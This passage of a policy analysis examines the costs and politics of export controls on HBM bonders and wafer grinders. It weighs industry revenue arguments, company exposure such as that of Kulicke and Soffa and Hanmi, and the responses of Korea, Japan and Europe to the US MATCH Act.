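The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members earn more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, has made the revenue argument most fully, in comments to the Commerce Department (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). The SIA argues that chip companies must spend very heavily on research and capital, and that foreign customers pay for most of this because American companies make more than 80 per cent of their sales abroad. China is the largest single market, with 31 per cent of global chip sales and 35 per cent of American companies' sales in 2022. If a control shuts American companies out of China, the SIA warns, they will have less money to develop the next generation of products, and the United States may lose the technological lead that the control was meant to protect.

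Fourteen months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put the foreign share of revenue lower, at roughly 70 per cent, and said its industry spends about 20 per cent of revenue on research. If every dollar of sales supports research equally, a company that spends at this rate and makes 35 per cent of its sales in China gets 35 per cent of its research money there, or about 7 per cent of its revenue.

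These percentages cover sales of chips, not the machines that make them. The SIA says China is also the largest market for chip equipment but gives no figure. A company that sells bonders could depend on China much more or much less than one that sells processors.

### How much revenue a control would put at risk

A toolmaker that earns 35 per cent of its revenue in China would not lose 35 per cent of its revenue under most controls. The rule would cover only some of the products it sells there, and customers elsewhere would buy some of the machines that China could not. The direct loss is

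loss = revenue × China share × share of China sales controlled × share that cannot be resold elsewhere

Take an invented company with revenue of 1,000, of which 35 per cent comes from China. A new rule covers a fifth of its China sales, and other buyers take half of the machines affected:

1,000 × 35% × 20% × 50% = 35, or 3.5 per cent of revenue

The other rows in this table are also invented, and all but the last change one number at a time.

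| Case | China share | Controlled | Cannot be resold | Loss on revenue of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 35% | 20% | 50% | 35 |
| More dependent on China | 55% | 20% | 50% | 55 |
| Rule limited to a few HBM tools | 35% | 5% | 50% | about 9 |
| Rule on everything the company sells | 35% | 100% | 50% | 175 |
| Order book nearly full | 35% | 20% | 10% | 7 |
| No other buyers | 35% | 20% | 100% | 70 |
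| Everything controlled, no other buyers | 35% | 100% | 100% | 350 |

Anyone who quotes the China share as the likely loss is assuming the last row.

Kulicke and Soffa, the Singapore bonder maker, reported that customers headquartered in China provided 53.5 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025. It warned investors that these sales carry heightened risk from both governments' trade and export-control policies. Its revenue that year was $654 million, according to finanzen.ch's *Kulicke Soffa Industries hat die Zahlen zum jüngsten Quartal vorgelegt* (2026), so those customers spent about $350 million.

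Much of that money was unrelated to memory stacks. The company sells ball and wedge bonders, which connect a chip to its package with fine metal wire, to makers of ordinary chips, car electronics and power devices. TC bonders are a smaller business. The company forecasts more than $100 million in revenue from them in 2026, according to StatementDog's *庫力索法 (KLIC) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of an earnings call. That would be about 8.5 per cent of the company's total fiscal 2026 revenue of $1.18 billion.

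If Chinese customers accounted for the same share of TC bonder sales as of the company's other sales, a ban on selling them TC bonders would affect about $54 million, or 4.5 per cent of revenue, even if the company sold none of those machines to other customers instead. The true figure could be well above or below that, because Chinese customers may buy a quite different mix of products. A control on HBM stacking alone would affect less revenue, because the company also sells TC bonders for joining processor chips and, according to StatementDog, expects new technologies such as HBM to reach volume production mostly in 2027.

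The 53.5 per cent figure is also a flawed measure of exposure because Kulicke and Soffa counts customers by headquarters, whereas a countrywide control depends on where the machine goes. The company notes that American customers may ask it to deliver to their packaging plants in China. A countrywide rule would stop those deliveries, which the figure excludes, but would not affect deliveries to a Chinese company's plant in, say, Malaysia.

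The wording of a rule determines how much of a toolmaker's China business it covers. A rule that named TC bonders would not cover Kulicke and Soffa's wire bonders. The MATCH Act's provisions on particular plants would require a licence for a wire bonder going to CXMT too, but the same machine could still go to a packaging house that made nothing advanced. McGuire's proposal to control every tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers might cover most of a grinder maker's range, since the same grinders also thin wafers for image sensors and power chips.

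The formula can overstate the cost of a control because the company would lose some sales anyway. The Next Web reports that China now requires its chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, which threatens an estimated $18 billion a year in American equipment sales. If a fifth of the controlled sales in the starting case would have gone to Chinese suppliers even without the control, the control costs the company 28 instead of 35.

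It can also understate the cost. A company that loses a machine sale also loses the next ten years of spare parts and servicing for that machine, and a grinder maker loses sales of diamond wheels too. The SIA also describes a "chilling effect", in which foreign customers not covered by any rule avoid American products because they fear delays under a future one. This loss would be harder to measure, and the SIA does not estimate it.

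### From lost sales to lost research

A small loss of sales could mean a proportionally larger cut in research. Suppose the invented company spends 20 per cent of its revenue, or 200, on research. If research shrinks in line with sales, a loss of 35 takes 7 from the research budget, a cut of 3.5 per cent. But a company cannot quickly reduce some of its costs. StatementDog gives Kulicke and Soffa's expected gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, as about 49 per cent. At that margin, the lost sales would have left about 17 to pay for everything else. If managers took the whole 17 from research, the cut would be nearly 9 per cent.

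Instead of cutting research, toolmakers could accept lower profits or buy back fewer shares. Kulicke and Soffa spent about $96 million on buybacks in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the $54 million of TC bonder sales in the estimate above, so it's hard to argue that losing those sales would force it to cut research.

The SIA's evidence for this step is thin. Its "virtuous innovation cycle", in which sales pay for research and research brings more sales, comes from a Boston Consulting Group report published in March 2020, more than two years before the main controls began. It also quotes a Commerce Department assessment from December 2023, which says only that export controls "may reduce" the funds available for research. In its 2025 comments, the SIA asked the department to evaluate how well past controls had worked and what they had cost American industry. That was a fair request, and it suggests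 the SIA did not think anyone had yet measured the damage.

Sales to China fell after the October 2022 controls. The Korea Economic Institute's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and Their Implications to Korea* describes a severe decline in chip-equipment imports both in regions of China where Chinese chipmakers dominate and in other regions where foreign companies have plants. Korean equipment exports fell notably in every region.

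The big American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all reported in their annual accounts that they spent more on research in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022. This is evidence against any simple prediction that a new control on China sales means a smaller research budget. It doesn't prove that controls are harmless to research. The companies' total sales also grew over those years, partly because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling the tools they could still buy, and the companies might have spent even more on research without the controls. All three also make mainly front-end equipment, and a smaller bonder company would be less able to absorb a loss.

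### Would other customers buy the machines?

The last term in the formula depends mostly on how busy the factory is. A toolmaker with a long queue of orders can ship a refused machine, or at least the next one off the line, to another customer, while one with idle capacity loses the whole sale.

Hanmi's July 2026 warning of a shortage from 2027, which Hsiao reported, therefore complicates the industry's case. If the warning is right, Hanmi could lose its Chinese orders and still sell every machine it makes. The controls could also take effect during the shortage. If Congress passed the MATCH Act around the turn of the year, allied governments would have until between the end of May and the end of October 2027, depending on the text and on extensions, to impose the controls before Washington applied them itself.

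Other figures also point to strong demand outside China. Kulicke and Soffa's revenue rose 81 per cent in fiscal 2026. The increase of about $526 million was greater than all its sales to Chinese customers the year before, though some of the growth presumably came from China. The trade group SEMI, which represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, wrote to four members of the US cabinet that month about a shortage of memory chips. Its letter, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), projects that spending on DRAM fab equipment will rise 29 per cent in 2026, to $37 billion. The letter does not mention bonders or grinders, but memory makers that add HBM wafers also need machines to thin and stack them.

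The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that supports the MATCH Act, calls the lost revenue for chip equipment as a whole "real but manageable" (CNAS, 2026). It cites fast-growing demand for AI chips and the many new plants that chipmakers are building and equipping.

Hanmi's own forecasts deserve some caution, however. In July 2024 it was aiming for sales of 2 trillion won in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor "2026 Sales Target of 2 Trillion Won"*. By March 2026 its chairman was predicting more than 250 billion won a quarter from the second quarter, or more than 750 billion won over the rest of the year. To reach the old target, Hanmi would have needed to sell more than twice as much, even with a respectable first quarter.

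Hanmi Semiconductor was hardly turning customers away, at least in the spring of 2026. In *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, Hong (2026) asked in June whether a new order from SK Hynix could end the company's first-quarter slump. At roughly 3 billion won per machine, the order was for about 15 machines. Hanmi's factories could already make 22 TC bonders a month in 2024, so the order would have kept them busy for about three weeks.

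Orders then improved. EMSNow's *HANMI Semiconductor Expands Presence in U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* reproduces a company statement in which the chairman said that TC bonder orders were concentrated in the second quarter and would accelerate later in the year. Longer-term forecasts are more modest. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Achieves Record-High Sales in 2025* reported in February that the research firm TechInsights expects the TC bonder market to grow about 13 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. At that rate the market would be about 84 per cent bigger after five years, and a supplier that keeps adding capacity could probably meet the demand. SEMI expects growth in memory makers' equipment spending to slow from 29 per cent in 2026 to 11 per cent in 2027.

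If Hanmi is right, the resale argument holds for the next year or two and weakens after that. Hanmi is expanding its output, and once it catches up with demand, each refused Chinese order will again be a lost sale. The argument also can't be extended to grinders on this evidence, because Hanmi's warning doesn't cover order backlogs at Disco or Tokyo Seimitsu.

### Hanmi in Shanghai

TrendForce relayed a May 2025 rumour that Hanmi would stop shipping TC bonders to China. It also cited an earlier Korean report that demand for Hanmi's tools was rising abroad, especially from Micron and Chinese memory makers. If Hanmi did stop, it gave up a growing business before any law required it to, and a formal control on the same machines would cost it little more.

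Ten months later, Hanmi did not appear to be leaving China. It was an official sponsor of SEMICON China, the Shanghai trade fair where it showed its three new machines in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that unnamed foundries (contract chipmakers) in China and Taiwan had recently asked for equipment and that Hanmi was about to supply them.

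Two of the three machines were "2.5D" bonders, which assemble accelerators from processors and finished HBM, so a Chinese foundry that bought one would still need a supply of HBM. Asia Business Daily describes the third, the wide TC bonder, in the same way, but ZDNet Korea says it is for making the next generation of HBM, whose chips will be larger and have more vertical connections. Hanmi planned to start selling the wide TC bonder in the second half of 2026.

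The May report and the Shanghai display could both be accurate, because Hanmi may have stopped selling stacking machines to Chinese memory makers while still selling 2.5D machines to Chinese foundries. The wide TC bonder slightly weakens this explanation, since a company that had given up on Chinese HBM makers would have less reason to introduce an HBM machine in Shanghai. But companies show their best products at every large fair, and exhibiting a machine doesn't mean they have sold it. No public evidence shows whether Hanmi has sold a stacking machine to a Chinese memory maker since May 2025.

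Hanmi's conduct therefore suggests that it wants Chinese business, but is weaker evidence that it depends on that business. The company is also setting up an American subsidiary by the end of 2026, and its best-known customers, SK Hynix and Micron, are outside China.

### Rules that bind some sellers and not others

The industry's other main complaint is about controls that only the US imposes, and it would matter even if the lost sales were small. SEMI argues in its standing policy page, *Trade & Export Control*, that when buyers can get equivalent goods from foreign suppliers, unilateral US restrictions hurt firms that operate in America and do little to keep the goods from the buyers Washington worries about. SEMI wants narrow controls that every supplier country applies.

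According to the SIA's 2024 comments, an American toolmaker could not send any equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, even a tool on no control list, or service equipment already there. Competitors from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could sell the same fab anything their own governments had not listed, and could keep their engineers on site. The difference in servicing remained in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk. The SIA worries that the foreign competitors will spend the extra income on research and eventually overtake the Americans. It points out that Congress said in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

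The Commerce Department tried to soften the effect by looking favourably on licence applications where a foreign product does the same job. The SIA replied that this does not make the competition fair:

- The American company still has to apply and its foreign competitor does not.
- Many companies have waited years for an answer.
- Preparing thousands of applications costs a good deal of money.

It also asked the department to speed up licences for comparable products once one company has received a licence, because otherwise the first company approved wins the customer.

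The same complaint applies to bonders, but there the companies at a disadvantage are in Singapore, not the United States. Kulicke and Soffa and ASMPT must apply to Washington for a licence before they ship a 3B991 bonder from Singapore to a Chinese plant with a Footnote 5 designation, while Hanmi can ship from Korea without one. Washington may approve the application, but a buyer in a hurry will probably order from Hanmi. By the SIA's reasoning, the present rules do little to keep TC bonders out of these plants and mainly help a Korean company compete against two in Singapore.

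Kulicke and Soffa's figures don't show that this has hurt it much so far. Chinese customers provided 53.3 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2024 and 53.5 per cent in fiscal 2025, the year in which the December 2024 rules took effect. Most of its Chinese customers may be ordinary packaging companies without a Footnote 5 mark.

Evidence from the SIA itself complicates the claim that another supplier always steps in. In its discussion of licensing, the SIA says that "second sourcing" is difficult and expensive, and therefore rare, because customers build chip products so tightly into their own. If bonders are similar, a Chinese memory maker that has tuned its process to one company's machine can't change suppliers quickly. A control on that company would then cause more delay than the foreign-availability argument implies, and the company would find it harder to win the customer back later.

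The other is the fall in Korean exports to China after October 2022, which should have risen if Korean toolmakers had simply taken over the orders American companies lost. The Korea Economic Institute attributes the fall to Korean tools being complements to American ones. A fab that can't buy an American etcher may not finish its production line, and then it doesn't need the Korean machine next to the etcher either. This conflicts with the SIA's account of eager foreign competitors, though it gives Korean companies a different reason to dislike the controls. Bonders and grinders are also complements, since a memory maker needs both to build a stack. A control on bonders alone could therefore reduce Disco's grinder sales in China, and a control on grinders could reduce Hanmi's bonder sales there.

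Trade groups also object to how the government makes the rules. In January 2025 a group of associations complained to the president, in NFTC's *Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025), that the government had published a new framework for AI exports without first asking industry for comment. They expected a further rule within days that would tighten the controls on HBM, although the December 2024 rule it would amend was still open for public comment. This procedural objection would not by itself justify leaving bonders uncontrolled, but it has some practical weight for these machines, because engineers at the companies concerned could have told officials how badly the old wording of 3B991 fits a modern TC bonder.

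### Why the complaint leads to wider controls

A government can even out export rules across countries by removing its own controls or by persuading other governments to adopt them. In its 2024 comments, the SIA asked for the second approach, urging the Commerce Department to work "quickly and aggressively" to convince allies to adopt comparable controls. Under its proposal, all participating countries would have the same list of items, licence exceptions, licensing policy, and end-user and end-use controls. A "no undercut" rule would also bar any country from approving a sale that another had refused.

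Much of this resembles the MATCH Act, which came two years later. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), directs American officials to seek countrywide controls from allies, or other controls with "the same practical effect". Its sponsors use the industry's complaint to argue for the bill. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts says that US restrictions on chip equipment are stronger than those of close allies. Senator Ricketts (2026) promises that the bill will apply controls uniformly to American and allied companies. This does not show that the SIA supports the bill, which would extend controls the association already considers too broad. The association's top recommendation in *SIA Comments Affiliates Rule* (2025), its October 2025 comments on a rule about affiliates of listed companies,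 was to avoid unilateral controls.

For bonders and grinders, the complaint about uneven rules therefore applies mainly to a badly designed control. It would be much weaker against one that Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European supplier countries all joined. Foreign availability would then depend on whether Chinese toolmakers could supply the machines themselves. Toolmakers outside China would still lose revenue, and almost all of the companies affected would be Asian or European.

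Chiang and Lin reported in *South Korean chip tool makers voice apprehension over SIA's lobby* in early 2024 that Korean toolmakers were uneasy because the SIA was said to be pressing the Biden administration to make Japanese and Korean equipment suppliers follow the same restrictions as others. The German optics company Zeiss, which supplies ASML, also objected to the American measures in December 2026, warning that they would put a disproportionate burden on European technology companies, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss's interest is in lithography, but a countrywide control on bonders would also affect European companies, since Besi, EV Group and SUSS all make them.

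So toolmakers' interests differ by country. An American toolmaker that already faces strict controls gains when its foreign competitors face them too, but a Korean or Japanese toolmaker benefits from the current uneven rules and would lose that advantage if the controls became multilateral. An American trade group's call for multilateral controls is therefore not evidence that Hanmi or Disco wants them.

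Korean companies' reaction to the December 2024 rules fits this pattern. Four days after Washington announced the rules, Korean toolmakers met trade ministry officials in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency'* reported that the companies said the final text had removed some of the uncertainty and that talks between the two governments had taken partial account of their position. Eight companies attended, including Wonik IPS, Jusung Engineering and SEMES, but not Hanmi or Hanwha Semitech, and the report does not mention bonders. The companies spent much of the meeting asking for tax credits and looser limits on researchers' working hours. They also expected the next American administration to change the policy, and asked the Korean government to protect their interests when that happened.

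## The Korean and Japanese governments: sovereignty, factories in China and retaliation

Neither the South Korean nor the Japanese government has publicly objected to export controls on bonders or wafer-thinning tools in particular. The only evidence of their views is what they have said and done about chip equipment in general. Their cooperation matters because South Korea's Hanmi leads in TC bonders and Japan's Disco leads in grinders. If Seoul and Tokyo refused to help, a control would rest entirely on American jurisdiction over Korean and Japanese machines.

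Some of that evidence is stronger than the rest. A minister who tells parliament that a bill is unacceptable has taken a position. Press reports of private lobbying suggest a position, usually on one narrow point. The absence of a Korean or Japanese rule on grinders is weak evidence of opposition by itself, because a government that has never adopted a control may oppose it, lack the legal power to adopt it, or never have considered it.

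### What Seoul has said

The Korean trade ministry reacted mildly to the American rules of December 2024. It said the equipment controls applied only to cutting-edge products and would affect a "small" number of Korean firms, according to a Yonhap report in Bizz Buzz. Asia Business Daily explained at the time that Korea was not among the 33 exempt countries because it had not adopted equipment controls equivalent to America's. DIGITIMES noted that companies from countries with such controls would not need American licences, so Korea had a reason to adopt them. It had not done so, but this is weak evidence that it opposed the controls, because its ministry expected the American rules to have little effect on Korean firms.

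The ministry came closest to a public objection in August 2025, when Washington withdrew a standing permission for Korean-owned plants in China. It said it had been "stressing the importance of smooth operations" at those plants for global supply chains, according to The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025). The statement was about chipmakers, not toolmakers, and did not mention sovereignty.

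Seoul has been just as careful about the MATCH Act. 안 (2026) reported in *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* that the ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with semiconductor, AI and quantum technology companies in April 2026, to bring their concerns into trade negotiations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China* reported that by November the government was following the bill closely but had taken no concrete steps, because the legislation still had some way to go. It also reported that Seoul was reportedly working behind the scenes to resolve a dispute over equipment for one SK Hynix plant. This is reported private resistance, but it concerns American tools for a factory that makes storage chips.

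According to 경향신문's *더 강해진 미 대중 반도체 수출통제 법안…동맹국에 '수출통제 일치' 요구*, a newspaper report from April 2026, Korea is not a main producer of the tools the bill covers, and the risk is mainly to Korean plants in China. A control on TC bonders would affect Korea differently, because it would hit Hanmi directly.

A bonder control might also help Korean companies much larger than Hanmi. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, describes an argument that the MATCH Act could benefit Samsung and SK Hynix in the long run by slowing CXMT and YMTC and limiting their low-price competition. A bonder control would even more directly target a rival in HBM, the product where SK Hynix and Samsung most want to keep their lead. The Korean government would have to weigh that benefit against Hanmi's Chinese orders, and it might find a bonder control easier to accept than one on the etching and deposition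 tools that Korean plants in China need.

### The Korean-owned plants in China

In Xi'an, Samsung makes NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) estimates that Wuxi accounts for about 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM production and Dalian for around a fifth of its NAND capacity. All these plants use American equipment.

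In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security updated the plants' validated end-user status, a general authorisation that let them receive certain American tools without a licence for each one. The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would end this status, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said the administration wanted to close loopholes, particularly those that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

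Asia Business Daily's *"Avoiding the Worst"... U.S. Grants Annual Approval for Equipment Exports* reported a US government estimate that, without the status, the plants would have needed about 1,000 approvals a year, or about four every working day. The day before the status ended, Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that Washington had granted both companies an annual licence instead.

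The annual licence is narrower than the old authorisation. It limits quantities and excludes equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). SK Hynix wants to put tools into an empty cleanroom at Dalian and argues that this should be allowed because the building already exists, but Washington appears to regard installing them as an expansion.

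SK Hynix's US subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York, and says it needs revenue from a larger Dalian operation to help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times. Kessler would not agree to more American tools for upgrades or expansion, though the department had not formally refused a licence. The two sides were still negotiating a separate licence for maintaining the Dalian plant in 2027.

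The Korean government may say so little in public because the country's largest companies need a new American licence every year, which gives it good reason to avoid a dispute with the department that issues it. Nobody in the government has given that explanation, however, and Seoul also has broader diplomatic reasons for restraint, including its membership of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains.

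A control on TC bonders for HBM would barely affect the Korean plants in China, which Reuters describes as bases for traditional memory. A countrywide control on grinders would affect them more, because packaging ordinary memory usually involves thinning and cutting wafers too. Disco would need a licence to supply SK Hynix's packaging and test plant in Chongqing or Samsung's in Suzhou, unless the control exempted foreign-owned plants.

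The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) says the MATCH Act's exemption for existing foreign-owned plants could cover Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, but the clause mentions only "exports", so it is unclear whether repairs, calibration and software updates are exempt. The article does not discuss Chongqing or Suzhou. Samsung and SK Hynix are also worried about servicing and are keeping Chinese toolmakers as backup suppliers partly for that reason, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

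### What Korean law already keeps at home

Korea has its own restrictions on sending memory technology to China, mainly the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. According to an SIA report quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Korea has used the act "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to mainland China that might harm Korean competitiveness, even those with no direct link to weapons.

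The act gives special protection to technologies on a government list, which has included assembly and testing technology for DRAM of the 30-nanometre class and below. On a plain reading, that covers HBM packaging, so SK Hynix could not simply give CXMT its process for stacking chips.

However, Hanmi can sell a TC bonder without passing on the temperatures, pressures and timings SK Hynix uses, although an engineer who tunes the machine at a Chinese plant might bring some of that knowledge. Korean law therefore protects the know-how more clearly than the equipment. The law also shows that the Korean government doesn't object in principle to keeping stacking technology from China, at least when it makes the decision itself and Korean companies benefit.

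### What Japan controls, and what it would need to add a grinder

Japan has a much more developed list. In March 2023 it announced controls on 23 types of advanced chip equipment, and began enforcing them that July. They cover tools for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, but no grinders, dicing saws or bonders. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for a new type of transistor in September 2024 and updated the controls again in January 2025, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the full version of the CSIS study (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

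Japan controls these exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires licences for specified goods, and lets the government act outside the international control regimes when it considers that an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". Tokyo relied on this power to control its 23 tools. To add a wafer grinder, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry would have to argue that it meets the same test. The ministry would presumably argue that grinders are used to make HBM, which goes into AI accelerators, which have military uses. That argument has more steps than the one for a lithography machine, though it is not absurd.

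A Japanese listing would also work differently from an American one. When Japan announced its 2023 controls, its trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country. Japan does not presume that it will refuse a licence, so a Chinese memory maker might still get a listed grinder. The table shows what the main supplier countries could do as of March 2025.

| Power | United States | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands and Germany |
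|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a chip tool to its own list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes | Mainly weapons-related and military users | Yes, but more limited than the US | Only through sanctions |
| Restrict servicing of advanced chip tools | Yes | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
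| Control foreign-made goods as the US does | Yes | No | No | No |

Any of these governments could therefore add bonders or grinders to a control list. Allen and Goldston conclude that a shortage of legal powers cannot fully explain why allies have lagged behind Washington, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter. The MATCH Act's other restrictions would be harder to adopt. An ally might need a new law to stop its engineers from servicing a CXMT plant, and the bill would give it 150 to 300 days to act, depending on the version and on extensions.

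Japan also has a lot of business to lose. China accounted for around half of Japan's chip-equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024. That figure covers everything from cleaning machines to coating tools and does not show Disco's or Tokyo Seimitsu's sales there separately. Still, it helps explain why Tokyo might prefer a short list.

Tom's Hardware reported that, as of April 2026, Japan and the Netherlands had both declined to comment publicly on the MATCH Act. The Dutch have since become the bill's most vocal foreign opponents, while no comparable Japanese campaign has appeared in public.

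### The fear of Chinese retaliation

The evidence that Japan fears retaliation comes mostly from news reports rather than official statements. Allen and Goldston cite a Bloomberg report from September 2024 that China had warned Japan of retaliation over possible new chip curbs. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Japan had negotiated with Washington for months to stay outside the extended American rules, fearing that China might otherwise block exports of gallium and graphite. The source for the Financial Times report here is a blog post by kimjc00, *US Semiconductor Sanctions on China, Including Samsung Electronics*, so the details may be inaccurate. Gallium goes into specialised chips and graphite into batteries, so retaliation for a control on grinders could hurt industries that have nothing to do with grinders.

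China has since used trade measures against Japan, though for other stated reasons. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list. The commerce ministry said it aimed to curb Japan's remilitarisation and nuclear ambitions, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (闫, 2026).

In September China acted against a Japanese chipmaking chemical, dichlorosilane. Importers now have to deposit up to 99.2 per cent of a shipment's value in cash with Chinese customs. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that Beijing called this a provisional anti-dumping measure and that Tokyo protested. Japan will evidently complain in public when a Chinese trade restriction hurts its companies. The measure differs from the threat over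 minerals because it makes a Japanese product harder to sell in China rather than cutting off something Japan needs.

This evidence makes the fear of retaliation reasonable, though it does not prove that Beijing would punish a control on grinders. The risk has not stopped Japan from adopting its 2023 controls and extending them twice. It may have influenced the form of those controls, since a list that names no country gives Beijing less to complain about.

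The risk of retaliation also gives the Japanese government a reason to want other countries to impose controls at the same time. China could direct its whole response at Japan if Japan alone controlled grinders. If Korea, Singapore and the Europeans also controlled bonders, China would have to spread its response across several suppliers or risk a dispute with all of them. The existing European controls still drew some anger from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

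### The European campaign against the MATCH Act

The Dutch government has made the clearest objection of any allied government. On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He said that linking the bill to the annual defence act had made it much more likely to pass, and that his main priority was to get the bill removed from the act. The next day ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

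Sjoerdsma took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him. Several ministers raised it with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing".

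Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in reporting quarrels among American allies. But its account of the meeting draws on Politico, as does a Korean article, *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (이, 2026), which names the same five countries. The ministers' statements are also on the record.

The campaign is about ASML and its lithography machines. Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". Germany's interest comes from Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. The reported statements do not mention the Dutch company Besi, its machines, or Germany's SUSS. Austria, where EV Group is based, is not among the five countries that backed the Dutch.

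These governments oppose a bill that could lead to a control on bonders, but that does not make them opponents of the control itself. Some of them might fight just as hard for Besi as for ASML. But a hybrid-bonder control would cost the Dutch economy far less than the restrictions on ASML, and the Dutch government might not think it worth a confrontation.

### How Washington answers

Supporters of the bill reply, as American toolmakers have complained, that gaps between allies' export controls shift sales without denying China the tools. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, made the same point about the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023. ChinaTalk describes a feeling in Congress that Washington has given the Netherlands and Japan enough time to catch up, especially on servicing.

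Delay in enforcing export controls appears to have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September respectively. China imported $5 billion of chip equipment in June and July of that year, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands. Stockpiling may not explain all of the increase, but the timing is consistent with it.

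Matching national control lists would also fail to cover equipment that companies ship from subsidiaries abroad. When Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for several chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in Korea, where the rule did not apply. Besi could avoid a Dutch control on exports from the Netherlands without building anything, because it already ships bonders from Malaysia. American officials can fairly say that a rule that follows the product across borders would cover bonders that national lists miss.

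The other American reply is that the bill puts diplomacy first. Representative Maggie Goodlander, one of its sponsors, calls it "standing shoulder to shoulder with our allies", according to Broadband Breakfast. The Dutch still see an offer to negotiate with a penalty for failure as an imposition. Washington may also struggle to use the time well. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements, and has sharply cut its contacts with foreign governments.

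The waiting period also gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. At its 2024 capacity of 22 machines a month, Hanmi could build about 110 TC bonders in 150 days and about 220 in 300 days. Most would go to customers outside China, but even a few dozen would matter to a memory maker that is still learning to stack HBM. A longer deadline therefore shows more respect for allies but makes the control less effective.

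### An objection to the control or to the way it is imposed?

The sovereignty objection is mainly to how restrictions are imposed. Someone who relies on it alone should accept the same restriction if their own government chose it. What allied governments have done partly supports this reading. The Netherlands, which argues that it must decide its own controls, has repeatedly extended its list of controlled chip tools. A Dutch minister cited growing security risks to justify the January 2025 additions. Germany added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to its national list in July 2024, and its officials told CSIS that they did so to align with the United States.

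Some of the European resistance is also to the restrictions themselves, not just to how they are imposed, although sovereignty is a more dignified reason to give than lost sales. If losing Chinese business would be disastrous for ASML, it would be just as disastrous under a Dutch rule. When Šefčovič offered coordination, he also claimed that Europe's controls are effective and have "no leakage", which implies that little needs fixing. Germany was reluctant in 2024 when American officials reportedly asked it to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, even though this was a request and not an order.

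Korea and Japan have not publicly made the Dutch argument, and their actions suggest different priorities. Seoul asks to be allowed to keep Korean plants in China running, and a bonder control that did not affect those plants would avoid most of that concern. Tokyo has accepted controls when it could write the list itself, name no country and decide each licence. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China's technological development without help from allies that make memory chips and chip equipment. Washington depends on allies even more for HBM stacking tools, because almost none of the main suppliers are American. That gives both governments some power to bargain over the terms.

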